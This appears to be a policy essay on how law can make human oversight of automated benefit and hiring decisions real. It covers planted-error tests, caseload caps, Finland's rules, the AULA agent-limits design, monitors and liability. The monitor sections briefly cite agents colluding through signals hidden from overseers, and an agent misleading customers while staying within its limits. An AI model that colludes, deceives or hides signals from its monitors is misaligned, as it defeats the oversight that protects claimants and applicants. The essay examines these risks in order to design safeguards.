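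The agency could run the test on 20,000 past claims. Testers would check that the software's decisions are correct, then alter 200 of them to contain realistic errors, such as a back payment counted as regular income. Reviewers would not know which decisions had been altered. If reviewers find 170 of the errors, their catch rate is 85%, with a margin of about five percentage points either way, so they just clear the 80% threshold. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 16 points, too wide to tell a good team from a poor one. Testers also need to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejected every decision would catch all the errors.

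At six minutes a claim, the test takes 2,000 hours, or just over eight working days for all 40 reviewers. If an experienced officer needs 45 minutes to create each error, that adds 150 hours, not counting the time needed to check the other files. People find frequent errors more easily than rare ones, so planting the same 200 errors among only 2,000 claims would cut review time by nine-tenths but make oversight look better than it is.

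The test must also run at a realistic pace. American smear screeners take a yearly test under another rule in the eCFR, which gives them up to two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each. That is two and a half times the average time per slide at the daily maximum. Moriarty told Paxton that the test had mainly made people better at taking it and does not identify those who perform badly in their daily work. If the agency tested its reviewers at 21.6 seconds a claim and they caught 60% of the errors, the agency would fail and could not start at that pace. It could then try again with fewer claims or more staff.

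Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, however much money they spend. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also measuring whether reviewers can find planted errors without the machine's help, which would at least show whether they were losing their skills.

Public bodies do not have to wait for legislation. The AI Act's main high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that until then contracts alone can settle whether a human fallback is real. An agency could require a catch rate in its purchase contract, although the supplier would reasonably want a say in the staffing that affects the result.

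### A duty to slow down or pause

A test before launch is weak evidence of whether reviewers can keep up two years later, when the agency has twice the claims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long items have been in the queue, the time spent on each approval and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. If the load exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the organisation must delay the system, pause its low-priority agents or add reviewers.

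> A clause could read, "If the backlog would take more than ten working days to review, or if reviewers miss more than 20% of planted errors in a month, the agency must slow the system enough to bring both figures back within these limits."

The agency would reach the backlog limit of 24,000 claims about five hours into its first eight-hour day, and would then have to slow the software to 2,400 claims a day. The remaining applications would still be waiting, but before the software processes them rather than after, so the clause should count the delay from the day a person applies.

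A backlog limit by itself could make oversight worse, because the quickest way to shorten a queue is to approve everything in it. The limit on missed errors guards against this. If the agency plants 20 errors a day among live claims, reviewing them takes only two hours of staff time, but somebody must intercept those the reviewers miss before any money or letter goes out. The clause uses a month rather than a week because a team that catches 85% of errors on average would fall below 80% about one week in 15 by chance.

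Under the laboratory rules, a screener who fails the yearly test twice can continue screening, but the laboratory must have somebody re-examine all their subsequent smears. After a third failure, the screener must stop at once and can resume only after at least 35 hours of further training and a passing score. An agency could likewise add a second reviewer before it halts anything.

Stopping a benefits system can leave people without food. A better version of the clause would let the software keep approving claims and hold back only refusals, as California's rule on insurance denials does. At a refusal rate of 30%, the agency's 40 reviewers would reach the backlog limit after two and a half days instead of about five hours. But claimants whose refusals are on hold would still not be paid, so they would need provisional payments, some of which the agency would have to recover.

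### A ban where nobody can oversee the system

> An illustrative clause could read, "No one may use an automated system for a decision listed in the schedule unless a form of human oversight for that use has passed the test this Act requires."

Article 14 of the AI Act implies a similar ban but provides no test for finding the systems it would cover. The model clause would provide one. It would also bar the organisation from using the system while the evidence was missing.

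The schedule should not list every important decision. Green sorts decisions by how much individual judgment they need and how strongly the evidence supports trusting the algorithm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy | Mainly or only people; algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

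Calculating a benefit from wage records needs little discretion. Green would let reliable software do this work, and thinks too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Judging whether a claimant had a good reason to leave a job needs a lot of discretion, so that decision belongs in the schedule.

Too broad a ban would be dangerous because it would outlaw automatic emergency braking in cars, which no driver can correct in time, and software that makes fewer mistakes than the people who would replace it. Rules for trading, driving and nuclear plants rely on automatic protection where people are too slow, and a sensible ban would exempt systems with comparable proof of safety. Green also wants to ban some uses, including police facial recognition, whatever the test shows, because good oversight would only make an unjust system harder to oppose.

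### At four million decisions a day

The agency's volume could rise a hundredfold without any more claimants if its software began to recalculate benefits whenever a wage record changed.

| Clause | 40,000 decisions a day | 4 million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to match the volume | 667 reviewers | 66,667 reviewers |
| Cap of 60 cases each | 40 reviewers cover 6% | 40 reviewers cover 0.06% |
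| Proof by testing | 200 planted errors in 20,000 files | Same size of test |
| Pause at ten days' backlog | After about five hours | After about three minutes |
| Ban without proven oversight | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |

No agency will hire 66,667 people to review its software's decisions. If the law still requires a person to review each one, the staffing, caseload and pause clauses in effect ban almost all of the new volume. The agency could keep using AI, but only for as many decisions as its reviewers could examine.

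The testing clause still works at high volume because the number of planted errors needed for a reliable result doesn't depend on volume. Forty people with 0.2 seconds per decision would fail the test, but the agency might pass with another arrangement, such as software that checks every decision and people who investigate what it flags. The outright ban still works too, because it depends on the same test and applies only if no arrangement passes.

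A fixed catch rate, though, can let more errors through as volume grows. If 1% of decisions are wrong and 80% of those errors are caught, 80 errors a day get through at the old volume and 8,000 at the new one, yet the agency complies in both cases. To keep the number at 80, the software's error rate would have to fall to 0.01%. *Flow-by-Flow* gives a milder example, in which AI triples the applications to a review agency and halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. A testing clause for a growing system should therefore also limit the number of serious errors that get through.

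### Slowness as a cost and as a protection

Critics argue that such limits lose the main benefit of automation, quick and cheap decisions for large numbers of people. The burden may also fall unevenly. Langer and colleagues worry about small companies that can't afford a compliance department, though their concern is as much about vague standards as about strict ones. Regulated organisations may strongly resist the limits. In 2007 the US patent office limited how many claims an applicant could include in a patent application as of right, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

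*Flow-by-Flow* replies that a right to submit something is not a right to immediate processing. Hospitals and traffic lights, for example, make people wait without turning them away. An overloaded office already rations attention by examining each case less carefully, and an explicit queue at least lets people see and contest the rationing. The paper acknowledges that delay falls hardest on people with few resources. Using assumed inputs rather than trial data, it also estimates that its own scheme, which limits submissions and scores each one by how much work it causes, would postpone overload by a median of only three years.

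Slowness also limits the damage from undiscovered errors. Suppose a flaw affects one claim in 1,000 and takes 30 days to discover. At 40,000 claims a day it harms 1,200 people, and at 2,400 a day it harms 72. The slower pace need not delay discovery, because the agency's 40 reviewers properly examine 2,400 claims a day at either pace. Cigna's history suggests that slowness can also discourage refusals of small bills, since the insurer used to pay many of them when refusing took a doctor's time.

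The drawback is that 37,600 people a day get no decision. Whether slowness protects them depends on what happens to them while they wait. Someone whom software wrongly flags as owing money is better off if the debt notice stays in the queue, as many Australians would have been under Robodebt, but someone who has applied for rent support is worse off with each day of delay. The critics are therefore largely right about decisions that people are waiting for, and the defenders are largely right about decisions that an institution imposes on people.

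A lender that has to review every refusal is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. A law that binds all lenders in a country removes this disadvantage against domestic rivals but not against foreign ones. California's stricter limit of 80 slides a day applied, according to Paxton, to any laboratory that screened slides from California, wherever that laboratory was. A caseload cap could likewise protect every applicant who lives in the country, whoever makes the decision. Regulators would need access to foreign lenders' records to enforce it. This remedy is unavailable between armies at war, because neither side can inspect how long the other spends on a target.

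## Drafting rules that place human judgment before and after the decision

A rule that ties AI use to review capacity would make the benefits agency cut its output from 40,000 claims a day to 2,400. Lawmakers who want the agency to decide all 40,000 have to accept that nobody will review most of them. They can still require people to set limits before the software acts, supervise the programs that check it, and correct its mistakes afterwards. In anticipatory oversight, as Baum and Laux describe it, people ask whether the range of decisions the system can make is narrow enough, rather than whether each decision was acceptable.

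### Finland's law on unseen decisions

Finland added rules of this kind to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 as Chapter 8b, which is published on Finlex (2003), the state's legal database. The chapter lets an authority close a case by software, with nobody reviewing the result, if nothing in the case calls for individual consideration or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that the authority drew up beforehand. People must be able to request a correction free of charge, and software may not decide that request. An authority can skip this safeguard only when the software grants a claim that concerns nobody else.

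The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) explains how one Finnish agency applies the law. Its software issues statements about jobseekers, which the bodies that pay unemployment benefit use. The processing rules cover cases that the legislation answers unambiguously and standard cases that officials have always decided the same way. If a jobseeker's information conflicts with other records, the rules can send the case to an official. The agency has named the people responsible for quality control and for handling errors. It uses only rule-based logic, with no AI that learns from data.

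This law doesn't need to assume that the number of routine claims is manageable, because people have settled in advance how to decide them. It must still assume that reviewers can handle the claims that need individual consideration. If those are 6% of all claims, the benefits agency's 40 reviewers can give all 2,400 of them six minutes each. At 10%, the agency needs 67 reviewers to spend as long on each.

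Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as routine. At the KEHA Centre, a head of unit presented the plan, a director approved it, and nobody can appeal against it, although a jobseeker can ask the employment authority to reconsider a statement or appeal against the benefit decision that follows. For far more powerful systems, LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes approval by the US Congress. It argues that if a few systems could do nearly all the work of entire departments, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of a department's head. Legislators could approve a system once, however many decisions it later made, but they would need expert help to understand it.

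### Limits for an agent that chooses its own steps

Finland's approach suits software that applies fixed rules. The hiring agent from the earlier example takes 425 steps to fill one vacancy and may take different steps next time, so nobody can write a rule for each step. People can instead limit what the agent may do.

*Law at the Speed of AI* calls this "judgment written in advance" and proposes a system for it, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA would register every agent to a responsible person or organisation and attach machine-readable legal documents to the agent. Before each act, a program would check the act against those documents, then allow, refuse or forward it, or escalate it to the responsible person. The paper likens that person to an investor who sets prices in advance for buying and selling shares. The trades are fairly the investor's own, even though the investor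 made no decision when they went through.

The table applies five kinds of limit to the two examples.

| Limit on | Benefits agency | Hiring agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | May approve claims, and refuse them only on listed grounds | May score and interview, but may not send rejections until a manager releases them | A wrong decision on a permitted ground |
| Targets | New claims for one benefit | People who applied for this vacancy | Unfair treatment of some of those people |
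| Spending | A daily ceiling on payments | €2,000 for advertising | Wrongful refusals, which cost nothing |
| Area | Claimants with income from one country only | Jobs at one office | Errors in ordinary domestic cases |
| Duration | Authority ends after 90 days unless people renew it | Authority ends when the vacancy closes | Harm within the period |

Software can enforce most of these limits reliably because it only has to compare numbers, dates and lists. The HALO Act would set similar limits on time, area and targets for weapons. But the spending limits protect the organisation far more than the claimant or applicant, so a law meant to protect claimants and applicants should focus on the grounds for refusing them.

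AULA also covers agents that create other agents. Each new agent's permissions derive from its creator's and can't be wider, so withdrawing the creator's authority also cancels the permissions derived from it. This wouldn't stop somebody from running a copy on outside hardware, but organisations that use the system would refuse to deal with the copy. Nobody has yet shown that the design works in practice, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

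### Situations nobody foresaw

Suppose the agency's rules allow the software to refuse anyone who misses two appointments. A flood then closes the roads around a city for three weeks, and 15,000 claimants miss both of theirs. Every refusal is within the software's authority, because nobody thought of floods when writing the grounds for refusal. An official who read even a few of the files would probably have noticed that the claimants lived in the same area.

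*Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that advance limits have this weakness. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system's objective omits something its designer cares about, the system often pushes that thing to an extreme. In one example, an agent running an online business stays within its spending ceiling and deals only with approved trading partners, but misleads customers about prices. AULA would add a program that compares each act with a standard in ordinary language, such as a ban on misleading customers, and escalates doubtful acts. This would probably catch some violations, but it relies on another AI system's judgment.

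*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) distinguishes between guaranteeing the structure of a process and guaranteeing the correctness of the judgments made within it. Engineers can build a process in which an agent cannot skip a mandatory approval or take steps in the wrong order, but this doesn't guarantee that any individual judgment is correct.

Sending unusual cases to a person can also fail if a flood produces too many at once. If all 15,000 claimants explain why they missed their appointments, and the rules refer each explanation to an official, the agency's 40 reviewers would need more than six working days to read them, even if they did nothing else. Under AULA, a limit on the rate of escalations would then either narrow the software's authority or require a second person to approve each case. Narrowing its authority works for the hiring agent, which can pause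 until the manager catches up, but at the agency it would delay payments just when people need them. Requiring a second approver would be worse, because reviewers working in pairs would get through 1,200 cases a day instead of 2,400. The paper concedes that the architecture cannot control how well people judge the cases that reach them.

AULA also includes a program that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. If that person consistently approves a certain kind of act, the program can propose a permanent change to the limits, which the person approves once. This would save a careful reviewer a lot of time. But a reviewer who was rubber-stamping would leave the same record of constant approval, so the program could turn a tired reviewer's habit into a standing permission. A law that allows such changes should require somebody else to examine a sample of the earlier approvals first.

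### Whether a monitor can stand in for natural persons

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people ("natural persons") can effectively oversee a high-risk system. It does not bar them from using software to do so. Opinions differ on how much of the oversight they may leave to software. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission website, one contributor expects organisations to rely on AI monitors to gather most of the evidence of oversight. Another replies that a monitor can confirm that somebody performed an oversight step, but cannot supply that person's reasons if nobody recorded them.

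Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer provides a clearer test. It requires a person who is systematically prepared for the role and can consciously monitor operations and intervene, so as to reduce risks substantially. A monitor that flags suspicious decisions for this person lets them oversee more. But a person who only gets a monthly message that the monitor is running is not overseeing the system in any useful sense. A regulator could check which is the case by planting errors that the monitor is known to miss and seeing whether the person notices them.

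An automated monitor does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because a decision made by two programs is still solely automated. The agency would need one of the article's exceptions. The KEHA Centre relies on the exception for decisions that national law authorises.

Monitors could help the benefits agency make good use of its reviewers' time. Suppose 400 of the 40,000 daily decisions are wrong, and a monitor flags 2,000 decisions that include 360 of the errors. The reviewers examine all 2,000 and use their remaining time to check 400 of the other decisions at random. Errors make up 18% of the flagged claims, compared with 1% of all claims. This should make reviewers more alert, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The other 40 errors are among the 38,000 unflagged decisions, and the random checks include one of them about every two and a half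 days.

At four million decisions a day, the same monitor would flag 200,000. The reviewers could keep up only if it flagged at most 0.06% of decisions, so the agency would need a far more selective monitor or have to let software settle most of the flagged cases as well.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

The agency might add a second monitor to catch the 40 errors that the first one misses. If the second also misses 10% of errors, and its failures are independent of the first's, only four errors a day get through. But if 30 of the 40 have a cause that neither monitor can detect, such as an unusual kind of payslip, the second catches nine of the other ten and 31 get through. Each monitor still catches 90% of errors when tested alone, so separate tests would not reveal that both miss the same errors.

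*Law at the Speed of AI* gives two reasons to expect AI systems to fail together. Language models tend to rate their own output more favourably than other models' output, and agents can collude through signals hidden from an overseer. AULA therefore allows the legal documents to require a monitor built on a different model from the agent's. This is sensible, but two different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same faulty wage record. A law should require organisations to test the monitors together and measure how many planted errors get past all of them.

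AULA's learned monitor may reduce an agent's authority but never extend it, so a faulty monitor cannot authorise something the limits forbid. The paper notes that too much restriction can also do harm, for example by making a company break a contract, and would cap the monitor's power to restrict the agent. A benefits agency needs such a cap, because a monitor that wrongly blocks a payment does as much damage to the claimant as software that wrongly refuses it.

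### Correcting everyone the same error affected

Case-by-case appeals correct few of the mistakes that software repeats. If a flaw causes 1,200 people to be wrongly refused and 5% of them appeal, the share Cigna expected, 1,140 get no review. Lawmakers could close this gap with wording such as the following.

> "When an authority confirms that a software error caused a wrong decision, it must within 30 days identify every other decision the error could have affected, reopen those decisions without waiting for a request, and tell each person the result."

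Finland has two of the things an agency needs to correct past decisions based on a faulty rule. According to Finlex, an authority can correct a decision on its own initiative within five years. For at least five years after a case closes, the KEHA Centre can also show which processing rules it applied and where an official took part, so it should be able to find the other affected cases. This would be harder with a learning system, which may have no single rule to search for. The agency would have to run the corrected system on old claims and reopen those with a different result.

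Someone has to find a flaw before the agency can correct it, and auditors can do this by comparing outcomes between groups. An agency that makes 40,000 decisions a day has ample data. The hiring agent has 200 applicants, of whom perhaps 30 have had career breaks. If career breaks made no difference, three of those 30 would reach the top 20 on average, but there would still be about a 16% chance that only one or none did. The company would need to combine results from many vacancies to distinguish bias from chance, and a small employer might never fill enough of them. A regulator could instead require the supplier to pool results from all its customers.

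Someone other than the staff who wrote the limits should audit the outcomes, because those staff have an interest in finding that the limits work. Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight between people who watch individual decisions, people who review overall patterns and people who check legal compliance.

The right to contest a decision remains necessary for errors that affect only one person. Finland requires a human to handle correction requests, which guarantees a hearing to those who ask, but chapter 8b sets no staffing level for this work. India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens* covers a study by Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the statements submitted while Finland drafted its legislation. The main conclusion is that digital administration turns individuals into unpaid quality controllers who have to find the agency's mistakes themselves.

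### Making somebody pay

Liability could give organisations a reason to prevent errors without specifying how many people they need. A regulator would judge the result, so the rule would not become outdated when the technology changed. In practice, such rules tend to become less strict. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that once a regulator issues guidance on how to comply, severe penalties for isolated failures are hard to justify. Companies then have to meet something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. A company could probably show due diligence by documenting its limits and monitors, even if those had missed an error.

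Courts tend to reject the argument that an AI system is to blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Proving a claim is a bigger obstacle for people harmed by AI. The EU withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive from the Commission's work programme in February 2025, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective in technically complex cases. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would seldom help someone whose only loss is a refused benefit.

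A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, goes furthest. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, and it makes their developers liable while exempting the organisations that use them. The institute's second bill, on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would make the adequacy of a model's control mechanisms one factor in deciding whether it is defective.

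*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* considers what contracts could achieve. A supplier says that competent people stand behind its AI, and the customer can't see whether this is true. The supplier can make the statement credible by promising a payment if the work fails, but only under this condition:

contract value ÷ chance of proving a failure ≤ promised payment ≤ the most that the supplier can pay and a court will enforce

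If the customer of a €100,000 contract has an 80% chance of proving a failure, the promised payment must be at least €125,000. Software built on the supplier's own model will overlook some failures, so a customer who uses it to check the work is less likely to prove one. If the chance of proof falls to 50%, the payment must rise to €200,000. In both cases, the promise is useless as a signal if a court awards only the actual loss of €100,000.

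Since 2015, English courts have been able to enforce an agreed payment larger than the actual loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. According to the paper, no known court has recognised maintaining human capability as such an interest. In its English example, expectations settle at either four times the actual loss or the loss alone, and the dividing line is 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, expectations can fall below that line and stay there after cover returns. The author calibrated the inputs, so the precise figures matter less than the mechanism. The paper also finds that parties can limit the damage by redrafting the payment as part of the main bargain.

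These payments go to the customer, which here is the agency. To help claimants, a statute could give each wrongly refused person a fixed sum, perhaps €300, on top of the benefit owed. A flaw that affected 1,200 people would then cost the agency €360,000. That would justify some extra auditing, although taxpayers would bear the cost and the same sum might have little effect on a large private company.

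### Rules that change with volume, speed and capability

Scheduled reviews are the simplest way to keep limits current. The Platform Work Directive requires an evaluation at least every two years. If the number of decisions doubles every six months, it will be 16 times as high after two years. A trigger can start a review when something changes, regardless of the schedule.

AI laws already use the amount of computing used to train a model as a trigger. Some of the EU AI Act's duties depend on whether a developer trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier of the Institute for Law & AI, points out that computing keeps getting cheaper and that newer reasoning models have complicated the link between training and capability.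 Training operations also don't measure how many decisions a system makes. Regulators therefore need the power to update thresholds, but they could use it to weaken protection as easily as to strengthen it. Lawmakers could let a regulator tighten a threshold alone but require a parliamentary vote to loosen it.

A draft statute by Dean W. Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users for a developer's AI system, averaged over 12 months. It combines the users of similar products and related companies, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its business.

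A 12-month average reacts slowly. Suppose a duty starts at 400,000 decisions a day and the benefits agency goes from 40,000 a day to four million. The yearly average crosses the threshold after 34 days, by which time the agency has made 136 million decisions. A seven-day average crosses it on the first day. Drafters also have to choose what to count. Counting people works better for the hiring agent, because nobody has to settle which of its 425 steps are decisions. At the agency, where software could recalculate the same claimants' benefits every day, a count of people would not rise at all. A trigger could count both people and decisions.

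> "The operator must repeat its tests and renew its limits within 14 days if the seven-day average of decisions or of people affected doubles, if the time in which a person can reverse a typical decision halves, or if the system becomes able to take a new kind of action."

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests further triggers, including patterns in reported incidents, new high-stakes uses, and tests in which a model deceives people or acts outside its limits. It cautions that regulators need the technical expertise to interpret what they observe. Operators have little reason to look for capabilities that would bring them new duties, so an independent party should run the tests.

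O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a duty starts only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In their sample clause, which concerns dangerous biological capabilities, the law takes effect one month after the US commerce secretary finds that a suitable tool exists. The tool must evaluate models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, and be available to every company on fair terms. Lawfare compares the idea to sunrise clauses, which delay the start of a law.

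This trigger could work well for audits. A duty to compare refusals between groups every week might be too expensive for a small agency today and cheap in two years. But as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, harm may occur before the tools are available, and people refused in the meantime get no protection. O'Keefe and Frazier also accept that AI cannot take over tasks that require human input. A duty to give claimants a human hearing would therefore never start under this trigger. Lawmakers should give that duty a fixed start date.

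*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes going further by having an algorithm steer each AI system towards compliance as the law changes. That is plausible for a new spending ceiling but much harder for a word such as "effectively", which people must first translate into something software can measure.

### What the claimant and the applicant lose

Under the agency's new arrangements, most claimants get a decision without anyone reading their file. Those with ordinary claims and correct decisions lose little, and they may be paid weeks sooner. The 40 people a day whose wrong decisions the monitor misses are worse off than they would be with a careful reviewer. They must notice the mistake and object, or wait for an audit to find it. Someone in unusual circumstances also loses the chance that an official will see why the standard rule doesn't fit. But these claimants give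 up very little compared with the review they would otherwise get, because the agency's reviewers could spend only 21.6 seconds on each claim.

The applicant ranked 57th loses more. Limits on the agent may have prevented the crudest discrimination, but no person considered this application. An audit that combines 50 vacancies will come long after someone else has taken the job. The company can then pay compensation and correct the agent for future applicants.

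Lawmakers could restore some of this by letting claimants object before the decision. The agency would tell each claimant that it plans to refuse the claim, allow 14 days for a reply, and have an official read every reply before the refusal takes effect. The KEHA Centre already refers jobseekers' unprompted statements to an official. But with 12,000 refusals a day, if 20% of those claimants replied, reading the replies would occupy all 40 reviewers, and nobody would be left to examine the claims that the monitor flags.
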